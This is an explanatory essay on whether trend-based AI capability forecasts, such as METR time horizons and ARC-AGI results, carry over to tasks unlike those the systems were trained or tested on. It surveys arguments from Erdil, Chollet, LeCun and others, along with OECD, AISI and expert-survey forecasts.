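# Can AI capability forecasts be extended to situations the systems have not met before?

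## What it means to extend an AI trend to unfamiliar tasks

Capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and other data and use them to answer questions, write computer code or carry out longer jobs on a computer. Forecasters survey researchers, run prediction markets and model the supply of computing power, but much of their work relies on a simpler method. Someone gives successive systems the same test, plots the scores against release dates, fits a line and extends it.

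People who use such forecasts seldom care about the test itself. A ministry worried about jobs, or a firm that wants to hand over its bookkeeping, needs to know how well AI will do work that no test covers, and some of that work is unlike anything in the systems' training data. Test scores may well keep following the trend and still be a poor guide to how AI will do at such work.

### The chain of inference

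Forecasts of this sort start with the inputs to AI development. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power used for the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year. Training data grew about 2.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of between two and six. Models improve with some regularity as computing power increases, a pattern developers describe with scaling laws. Bengio and colleagues call these laws empirical regularities that may break down beyond the observed range.

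A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A percentage score on a single benchmark is hard to extend into the future because good systems soon reach the top of it, so forecasters prefer scales without a ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced one such scale, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes on METR's software tasks. Another scale without a ceiling is the capability index, a single score per model that statisticians estimate from its results on many benchmarks.

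METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for the time horizon since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Bengio and colleagues extended the seven-month trend and projected that AI systems would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate.

The last step applies that dated number to tasks outside the test. The earlier steps don't show by themselves that a system able to finish days of programming in 2030 will also finish days of accounting or laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues warn that even a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may be unable to build working software, though the two tasks are closely related.

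### Later dates and other kinds of task

Extrapolation means predicting values outside the range that anyone has measured. Extending an AI trend to unfamiliar tasks does this twice, to future dates and to new kinds of task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study drafted by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish whether the current trajectory will continue from whether it points to the right destination.

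Forecasters can discover errors about dates by waiting. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced growth by a factor of about 2.4. The old trend line was too shallow, and forecasters could steepen it. Errors about kinds of task can stay hidden much longer, because forecasters have no result to compare with the forecast until someone builds a test or tries the system on the job.

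A forecast can correctly predict when AI systems will reach a given time horizon on one kind of task and still be wrong about what they can do on others. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the horizon on software tasks will reach 16 hours by a certain month, and it does. She also predicts that the same system will manage any two days of office work, but it gets stuck on the website for expense claims. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, pointed to OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores. People took a median of about 112 seconds per chore and got roughly 73% of them right, while the best systems of the day got a little over 40%. Systems of the same period could find information in texts that would take most people days to read. These scores come from an earlier generation of systems, but they illustrate how much performance can differ between kinds of task at the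 same date. Even within software, the horizon has a narrower meaning than it seems to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to the work of a new hire or remote contractor, who lacks an established employee's background knowledge.

The two extrapolations can also overlap, because a forecast for a later date may involve tasks unlike those already tested. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a capability index rose by 0.55 units a year. They extended that rise for three years to reach a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, then converted the score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours. Even if a week means only forty working hours, 17 weeks is more than twenty times as long as the longest task, and a job of that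 length is arguably a different kind of job. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) see no a priori reason why newly built, longer tasks should keep the relation between human time and difficulty that holds for the present ones. An interval computed from the short tasks cannot account for the possibility that the long ones behave differently.

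One remedy is to measure more kinds of task. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on most text-based tasks, at minimally sufficient quality. The study gives forecasters a direct measurement of AI performance on office work, but the dates in its projection are still a guess, and its sample contains only work that suits a language model. Nguyen and Fithian add that human working time predicted AI success poorly across these tasks, as it did when METR tried video understanding. Forecasters who move to a new field may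 therefore need a measure other than the time horizon.

### Training and what lies outside it

The *training distribution* of a system is the range of examples it learned from. Anything outside that range is *out-of-distribution*, as an icy mountain road would be for a driver who has only driven in one flat town in summer. For language models, the range is enormous but uneven. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture.

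*Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A child who practises sums on a worksheet and then adds up a shopping bill has generalised. A child who had memorised the worksheet's answers would get the same mark on it without having generalised. *Transfer* is improvement in one domain from training in another, as when years of playing the piano make the organ easier to learn.

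A *verifiable task* is one whose result a program can check, such as solving a sudoku but not writing a letter of condolence. Verifiable tasks are cheap to test. They are also cheap to train on, because a developer can reward the model for each correct answer without paying a person to read it. Developers do this mostly with mathematics and code.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without intermediate steps answered that it was a sugar cube. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle's lines and settled on the coffee bean. Experts disagree about whether such gains extend beyond mathematics and programming,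 according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of the evidence comes from those two fields.

### Degrees of novelty

A *novel situation* is a task whose rules, content or setting differ from what the system was trained on, so a memorized solution is not enough. The difference can be slight or very large.

| Degree of novelty | Everyday example | What the solver must add to memory |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | A familiar recipe in another cook's phrasing | Recognition that it is the same recipe |
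| New instance of a known type | Tomorrow's sudoku | A known method, on new numbers |
| New combination of known skills | A holiday that must fit a budget, a diet and a train timetable | A way to make familiar skills work together |
| New rules that must be discovered | A board game without its rulebook | The rules, found by trying moves |
| A problem no one has solved | An open conjecture in mathematics | An answer that nobody could have written down before |

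Ranking tasks by novelty is different from ranking them by difficulty. A ten-year-old may work out an unfamiliar game in an afternoon, and a standard method that nobody had the patience to apply may settle an open conjecture. Even slight novelty can hurt performance. Bengio and colleagues report that accuracy on mathematics problems can fall significantly when someone adds irrelevant information to the question.

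In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a coarser scale that many test designers have since used or adapted. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position is at the bottom, because it faces no uncertainty and so does not generalise. Local generalisation handles new points from a known range, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation handles new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. New wording and new instances mostly call for local generalisation, while discovering rules is near the extreme end.

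It is easy to mistake a test of one degree of novelty for a test of another. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) describes a set of physics puzzles in which agents shoot at pigs. The designers made many puzzles from each template, so they could test an agent on new puzzles from templates it had trained on or from templates it had never met. One agent fires straight at the pigs without any physical reasoning. It scored exceptionally high, so the designers cautioned that success within familiar templates may reflect a special-purpose trick.

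Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer, because a developer who knows the test can build part of the solution into the system. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) applies the stricter standard to today's generative models, so that no test question may fall within a small distance of any training example. Outsiders can rarely check this for a model that learned from much of the internet. Some test questions, or close copies of them, may already be in the training data, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Bengio and colleagues note that most developers do not track or disclose it.

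### The constant gap and the growing gap

If a system does worse on unfamiliar tasks than on measured ones, the effect on a forecast depends on how that gap changes over time.

With a *constant gap*, the horizon on unfamiliar tasks is a fixed fraction, 1/*k*, of the measured horizon, and both grow at the same rate. If the measured horizon doubles every *D* months, the horizon on unfamiliar tasks reaches any given length log₂(*k*) × *D* months later. For a tenfold gap and a doubling time of 4 months, the delay is 3.32 × 4, or about 13 months. Each further factor of ten adds the same delay, so a hundredfold gap means about 27 months. The delay is longer when the trend is slower, and with a doubling time of 7 months, a tenfold gap means about 23 months.

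With a *growing gap*, performance on unfamiliar tasks improves more slowly than the measured trend. Suppose both horizons start at one hour, but the measured one doubles every 4 months and the one for unfamiliar tasks doubles every 8. After 24 months, the measured horizon has doubled six times, to 64 hours, and the other has doubled three times, to 8 hours. Adding a fixed delay to the forecast can't correct for this, because the delay is always half the time that has passed, which is 12 months after two years and 24 months after four.

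| Months from start | Measured tasks | Unfamiliar tasks, constant tenfold gap | Unfamiliar tasks, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.1 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6.4 hours | 8 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 51 hours | 23 hours |
| 48 | 4,096 hours | 410 hours | 64 hours |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how easily a tester could mistake one pattern for the other. At month 12 the growing gap looks like the milder problem. At month 24 the tester would find 6.4 hours in one case and 8 in the other, and could hardly tell them apart, yet two years later they differ more than sixfold. A single measurement of the shortfall, however careful, cannot show which pattern holds. That takes at least two measurements, some time apart, on tasks that have stayed unfamiliar in between. Such tasks are hard to find because once a type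 of task becomes a well-known test, developers can train on it, and the gap may close for that type while it stays open for the rest.

METR reports something close to the constant pattern, with similar exponential trends in other domains but at different absolute levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, a gap of three orders of magnitude would mean a delay of only 40 months. But these domains already had benchmarks and may be well inside the training distribution, so their trends provide little evidence about tasks whose rules a system must discover.

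Sarma and colleagues write that arguably the central disagreement in their field is whether larger versions of present systems will suffice or fundamentally new approaches are necessary. There are three main views on unfamiliar tasks. The first is that systems that become more capable on measured tasks also become more capable on unfamiliar ones. The second is that capability follows what developers train on, so progress would be fast where they have data and checkable answers, and slow in other areas until they focus on them. The third is that adapting to unfamiliar situations requires methods that current systems lack. In that case, more of the same training would continue the trend on measured tasks, but the gap between performance on those tasks and on unfamiliar ones would grow.

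## Arguments for and against expecting capability to carry over

### The argument from new skills

In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI systems could do. The table did not include question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation, which are now among the best-known uses of AI. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, reprints the table as a warning to forecasters.

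AI systems have repeatedly acquired skills that their predecessors lacked altogether. Erdil adds that most future economic gains will come from tasks that current systems cannot perform. He therefore concludes that forecasts that assume only improvements in today's skills will be far too low.

He argues that economists have made this mistake more than once. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that what computers could do depended on whether programmers could write rules for it. Over the next decade, models learned procedures that nobody had written down. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions cheap. That description fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 but not the ones that write and draw.

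Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. As Erdil reconstructs the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would pay for itself on 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the cost of these tasks by 15% makes them about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. But Acemoglu fixes the 20% at the start, so his estimate cannot rise if AI learns to do tasks outside that share.

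Erdil thinks trend lines often give the more reliable forecast of the rate of progress on tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent. For tasks that systems cannot do at all, the scores are near zero, and a straight line through them might put success decades or centuries away. For these tasks he prefers to reason from the human brain, which can do them and therefore shows what is sufficient to do them.

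The brain carries out roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first billion seconds of life (about 30 years). Developers have used that much computation to train a single model since about 2023, and on most tasks they can supply as much data as a person sees. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and Erdil estimates from physical limits on computation that the search took fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. The field has used perhaps 10³⁰ so far, which leaves 15 factors of ten below that limit, and he assumes each is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover 3 of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in his model, then adds that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a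 worse algorithm with more computation.

The result depends heavily on the even spread, which Erdil chose because he saw no simple way to narrow the range. It also concerns a single breakthrough, so forecasters cannot use it to predict when AI will manage any particular task. Erdil does suggest that AI should reach human level first where it has more data than people do and where evolution gave people no especially efficient method. By that reasoning, AI should reach human level in scientific work before perception and movement, even though most people find science harder.

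One argument for expecting capability to carry over is that the range of tasks AI systems can handle has widened for a decade, and a forecaster who extends other trends should extend this one too. Recent results give this argument some support. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

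However, this history covers a succession of systems, each built and trained to do more than the last. It gives good reason to expect that AI will eventually do many things it can't do now, but much less reason to expect that a finished system will cope in an unfamiliar setting. The difference may not matter to a ministry planning for 2035, but it does matter to a firm that wants to hand its bookkeeping over to an AI system next month.

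In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) doubts that rising benchmark scores are evidence of general competence. Practising for an IQ test raises people's marks but makes those marks worse predictors of their performance on other tasks. Fodor expects this problem to be worse with language models, because a developer can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a pupil. He also objects that some mathematics benchmarks check only the final number, which a model might reach by a shallow shortcut.

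Much of his evidence comes from models several generations old. The complaint about final numbers is also weaker now. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Astra solved two of 68 open problems with proofs that a program verified. The comparison with coached candidates still holds, because a higher score on one test is no evidence of how well that test predicts anything else.

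### The argument from training coverage

Perhaps AI systems gained new skills because developers trained them on new things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, contains an explicit version of this argument. The foundation is a non-profit that Chollet set up with Mike Knoop. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A reasoning model can automate a domain if the model underneath has enough knowledge of that domain and if an exact check can establish whether its answers are correct.
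2. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive.
3. Developers pay for this where they can assemble what they need and expect a return.
4. So AI will advance quickly in the domains they choose and slowly in the others.

Programming meets both conditions. Models have a huge amount of code to learn from, and a computer can run a new program to see whether it works. When solutions in a domain can be checked reliably, developers can also generate practice tasks. They have a model invent tasks of the same kind and try to solve them, train it on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, and repeat the process. After millions of tasks, almost any new one resembles something the model has practised, so it hardly needs to adapt. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or by design, with its two earlier sets of puzzles.

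Knowledge and an exact check may be enough for automation, but the argument's conclusion that progress will be slow elsewhere follows only if they are also necessary. Success rose on the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, even though people had to judge the output, which suggests that an exact check is not always necessary. As far as the two can be compared, the rise was slower than the growth of time horizons in software, but it was still substantial.

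Someone who expects capability to carry over can also accept the whole argument and reply that developers will create plenty of practice material for every domain. If they can do this for one domain, they can do it for a thousand, and few tasks will then be unfamiliar.

A rough calculation shows where this reply works. Suppose it costs a developer *C* to cover one kind of task, each completed task is worth *s*, people need it *n* times a year, and it keeps its present form for *T* years. Coverage pays if *s* × *n* × *T* is greater than *C*. At a cost of $1 million and a value of $10 per task, the developer needs 100,000 tasks to break even before the form changes. Ordinary invoices easily exceed that number, but repairs to the control software of a machine that only forty factories own do not. Even a common task can fall short if it changes quickly. If importers file 600,000 declarations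 a year under a tariff that changes every month, they file only 50,000 before the training is out of date.

These figures are invented, and the cost *C* will fall as models get better at writing tasks and checks for themselves. At $100,000, the developer in the example needs only 10,000 tasks, and the customs declarations become worth covering. Rare tasks would then follow common ones after a delay, much as they do with a constant gap. Cheaper training helps less when the examples do not exist yet. In the first weeks of an unknown disease, doctors have almost no cases for a model to learn from.

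Many rare tasks are unusual mixtures of common ones, so a model might manage them without specific training if its skills combine well. Training experiments can test how well skills combine.

The results for GPT-6 Astra fit the coverage argument in one respect, because the model improved sharply on unfamiliar games but not overall. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it the same overall score as its predecessor. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it ranked lower on workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse on customer support and on reasoning across long documents. Success on one kind of unfamiliar problem also does not guarantee success on another. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed a small model from the company Thinking Machines with 96.5% on the foundation's oldest puzzles and 2.55% on its games. More training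 on some tasks than on others would explain such uneven results, but the developers have not published enough about their training data for outsiders to confirm this.

### The argument from a missing ability

Chollet has long held that benchmark scores measure the wrong quantity. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Stripped of its weights, his formula says

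intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

*Priors* are what a system knows before it starts a task, and *experience* is the practice it then gets. *Generalisation difficulty* is higher when this practice prepares the system less well for the situations where it has to perform. The full version also weights tasks by their value and averages over the different courses of practice a system might follow.

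Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two people play chess equally well, but one needed 200 games to get there and the other 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A developer can keep raising a system's skill by adding experience without making it learn more efficiently. Efficiency matters most in unfamiliar situations, which offer little experience to learn from. If training has raised only skill, the trend in benchmark scores gives no evidence of how systems will perform in such situations. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports his argument that apparent progress in some of the models' weak areas came from people patching individual failures by hand.

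Chollet's assessment of current systems has changed considerably. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the first set of ARC puzzles in December 2024, he said that it could adapt to novel tasks, an ability earlier GPT models had never shown, and that everyone would have to update their intuitions (quoted in Willison 2024). The foundation's spring 2026 paper still described machines that adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation as well out of reach. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, around the same time, Chollet said any rapid improvement on the new games would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The improvement came within six months. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet then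 said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

The number of moves Astra used was more surprising than the score. When the software around Astra preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it solved.

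However, a count of moves covers only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it includes the experience Astra gained in the new game but not what it had learned in training. A person who had already played ten thousand puzzle games would also need few moves. The foundation keeps the test games private and made them unlike the public ones, so Astra is very unlikely to have memorised them, but broad practice on similar games could still account for some of its efficiency. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Knoop wrote "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

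Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of how the world behaves. To act sensibly in a situation it has never met, a system has to predict what each possible action would lead to and then choose among the outcomes. LeCun argues that a system can't learn to do this well enough from text and needs a model of the world that it builds largely from observation, such as video. If he is right, larger language models will keep improving at what people have written about but will remain unreliable where they have to foresee physical consequences.

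Astra's notes from the games partly answer LeCun. ARC Prize found that the model recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned, in a compact notation it had made up. A language model can therefore build a working model of a small unfamiliar world. But these worlds are grids of coloured cells that change only when the player acts, so LeCun could fairly respond that they are very different from a kitchen or a building site.

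Another argument against expecting capability to carry over is that a language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release. Experienced employees owe much of their usefulness to things they learned on the job, such as which supplier always delivers late. A model loses whatever it works out about a new workplace unless that fits into its notes or the text it is currently processing. On this argument, a system that cannot go on learning will keep working like a new employee in every unfamiliar job, however capable it was at the start.

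Chollet's research is partly an attempt to solve this. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3*, he wants to build a system at his laboratory, Ndea, that assembles solutions from a library of reusable parts and adds new parts as it solves more problems.

Better notes may provide much of the benefit of learning on the job without any change to the model. Astra's best score on the games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning and condensed long sessions, so some of its apparent inability to adapt was forgetting. But most people who solve one of these games take well under half an hour, and ten years' knowledge of a company may be much harder to write down. The test also does not measure whether playing forty-nine games makes a model better at the fiftieth, as learning on the job would require.

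### Evidence that would count against each view

Testers could distinguish between the first two views by measuring performance twice, a few years apart, on tasks that no developer trains on and no program can check. If scores stayed flat while time horizons in software kept doubling, that would be strong evidence against the expectation that capability carries over. Erdil could still say that the skills will come later, but forecasters could no longer use the measured trend to predict progress on unfamiliar tasks. If scores instead rose about as fast as those on heavily trained tasks, that would count against the coverage argument, unless its supporters could show that developers had trained on the tested tasks after all.

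The strongest evidence against the view that AI systems are missing an ability would be a system that learned a new kind of open-ended work with about as much practice as a person needs, and retained what it learned for later work. Chollet's standard for general intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, also requires the system to learn without task-specific human guidance. Astra's results in the games are already some evidence against the stronger versions of this view. It is hard to judge afterwards how much they count, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target that needs new tests as systems improve. Sceptics can avoid the suspicion that they are changing the standard to suit themselves by stating before a test is run what result would change their minds, as Chollet did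 in the spring of 2026.

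## What expert reports, surveys and forecasting models assume

Forecasters rarely publish a separate date for unfamiliar tasks. They usually build an assumption about such tasks into another part of the forecast, such as the definition of the event whose date experts are asked to estimate, or a single number in a model. A reader who sees only the date can't tell what the forecasters assumed.

### Where projections exist

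For mathematics, Bengio and colleagues quote a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict events. The forecast covers the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard problems written by mathematicians. FRI's experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of them by 2027 and expected it to solve 75% by 2030. For programming, Bengio and colleagues extend the trend in time horizons.

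They give much less evidence for other fields. They think trends suggest that AI could reach research level across specialised sciences within a few years, but the result they cite is from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which leading models already beat people with doctorates. They want researchers to test the models' reasoning skills far more widely in law and science before anyone decides how far those skills extend.

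Bengio and colleagues also report that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, an improvement that no trend line would have predicted. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Bengio and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave the practical effects highly uncertain, because the relationship between scores and real-world performance is poorly understood.

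### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

Governments have to plan before researchers can settle these questions, and some have turned to scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries. They reviewed evidence up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists and extrapolated trends. They consider all four plausible and do not assign them probabilities.

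| Scenario | Learning new skills in 2030 | Reasoning in 2030 | Length of software task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Largely absent | Still weak on novel and real-world problems | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Weak after release, though extra training for one job or industry helps | Research level in structured fields such as mathematics | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Some learning on the job | Better than experts in many fields, weaker in real-world and social settings | 24 days |
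| Progress accelerates | Continual, as in people | Better than experts in almost all fields | More than a month |

In the "progress slows" scenario, reasoning systems generalise less well than developers had hoped. Hobbs and colleagues combine this with rising costs, disappointed investors and a shortage of new ideas. If progress does slow by 2030, that alone won't show that poor generalisation was the cause.

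In the "progress continues" scenario, AI systems still can't learn continually the way people do. They approximate it with databases of key facts, frequent automatic retraining and the ability to process a lot of text at once. That might work for customs declarations under a tariff that changes every month, if the systems are retrained soon enough after each change.

All four main scenarios assume that different abilities will keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, but they do not establish what those rates are. All four are therefore consistent with the view that skill at unfamiliar problems already grows more slowly than skill at mathematics.

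Hobbs and colleagues describe departures from the pattern as variants. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of "progress stalls", systems get better at coding and mathematics, but the improvement doesn't extend far beyond their training data, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks grows. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "progress continues", systems carry out long tasks and produce useful creative work, but they tend to fail when a task requires them to learn and retain something that was not in their training data. A firm could give such a system a long project of a familiar kind but would have to keep explaining its own procedures.

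The task lengths in the table come from a simple calculation that starts with METR's 2025 figures for software: a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The "progress continues" scenario keeps that doubling time. In "progress slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "progress accelerates" each is 10% quicker. In "progress stalls" there is one more doubling and then none. Twice 741 minutes of scientific work appears as one day, so the days in these projections are 24 hours long. The 24 days in "progress continues" would be 72 eight-hour working days, or more than three months.

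Hobbs and colleagues apply the same method to driving and find a growing gap with programming. Tesla's driving software could manage 93 minutes without human intervention, not far short of the 137 minutes for programming, but its figure doubled only every 20 months. By mid-2030 in the "progress continues" scenario, driving reaches one day and programming reaches 24 days. The figure for computer chores starts at only 1.8 minutes but doubles every four months, so it overtakes programming and ends up beyond a month. Developers have trained systems on both driving and computer use, so these figures show how far two fields can diverge, but not how large the gap would be on tasks that nobody has trained systems for.

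Small changes to the assumptions have large effects. Under "progress accelerates", each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

The software figure for "progress stalls" is already out of date. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. Progress could still stall later, as Hobbs and colleagues allow, and METR's result doesn't rule out a stall in abilities its tasks don't test.

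The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* contains five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. On the slowest trajectory, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. A share of tasks is easy to understand, but it gives equal weight to tasks AI has practised extensively and tasks it has never encountered.

### The obstacles experts name

The specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected rapid progress on well-defined problems with good data, such as mathematics and programming. They expected slower progress on open-ended work whose results are hard to check, and on general problem solving outside narrow fields. One worry was that systems learn correlations without learning causes.

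The experts disagreed about how far AI systems could improve on novel problems. Some thought that more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, would make systems more inventive if the training tasks were also longer. Others thought that the design of current systems sets a fundamental limit. This is similar to the disagreement between people who expect developers to extend AI to new fields through training and people who think the systems lack a necessary ability.

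The evidence that Hobbs and colleagues collected doesn't settle whether models can handle situations they have not met before. Gains from training models to reason appear to carry over less widely than gains from *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. But researchers who examined the internal workings of models found that the models form new abstract concepts and use them in their predictions, which is hard to explain as memorisation. Models still fail, however, at some systematic reasoning tasks that go beyond their training data.

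*Understanding AI Trajectories*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines what prevented the AI systems of September 2025 from automating most cognitive labour. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues interviewed experts inside and outside the Institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with its research unit.

AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises a study that identified eight limitations, and it describes six of them. Systems did worse on tasks that are hard to verify, on tasks that take people a long time and in complex environments. They also lacked reliability, adaptability and original insight.

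AISI uses "adaptability" to mean learning on the job. A system might improve at this by making better use of the text it can hold at once, or developers might find quick ways to adjust its internal settings for a particular workplace. Some interviewees thought AGI would be impossible unless models keep learning after release.

AISI suggests two existing tests for tracking adaptability, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which measure how well a model keeps track of context. They cover only part of the problem, because a model could remember every detail of a long conversation and still be unable to work out a rule that nobody had told it. AISI also proposes watching for a more relevant sign, the use outside the laboratory of methods that let models change their own settings in response to new examples.

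Most interviewees agreed that current systems seriously lacked original insight. AI agents built to write scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. That finding is now dated, at least in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra has since solved two open problems. Such results are easiest to achieve in mathematics because a program can check the proof. In most other sciences, someone has to run an experiment to find out whether an original idea is correct.

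AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be sufficient for AGI, because it wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future. Its results therefore don't show how common any opinion is among experts in general. They do show that even people who are optimistic about larger models regarded adaptability as a barrier. The study heard from few experts who doubt that larger models will be enough, and those experts might have judged very differently how hard this barrier will be to overcome.

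These reports also share some experts. Jonas Sandbrink co-wrote the AISI study and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees. Yoshua Bengio, another interviewee, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which reprints the OECD scenarios. When all three publications describe the same weakness, that amounts to fewer than three independent opinions.

### What surveys ask people to date

Surveys reach many more experts than interviews do, but everyone has to answer the same question, and its wording greatly affects the answers. In a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole 69-year gap. Even when the definition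 stayed the same, asking the question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

Taken literally, "every task" includes unfamiliar tasks, but respondents may not have thought of them. A respondent who pictures the usual work of doctors and programmers will probably name an earlier year than one who pictures an epidemic of an unknown disease.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines general AI by specific achievements. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the definition requires some robotics but not long independent work or new scientific insight. An AI system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the site attracts people unusually interested in AI. In July 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was October 2032.

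FRI uses a much more demanding definition. Since June 2025 it has repeatedly surveyed the same panel of AI specialists, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and 60 *superforecasters*, who have very accurate records in predicting political and economic events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

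*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, defines AGI as a system that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on this happening, so an expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

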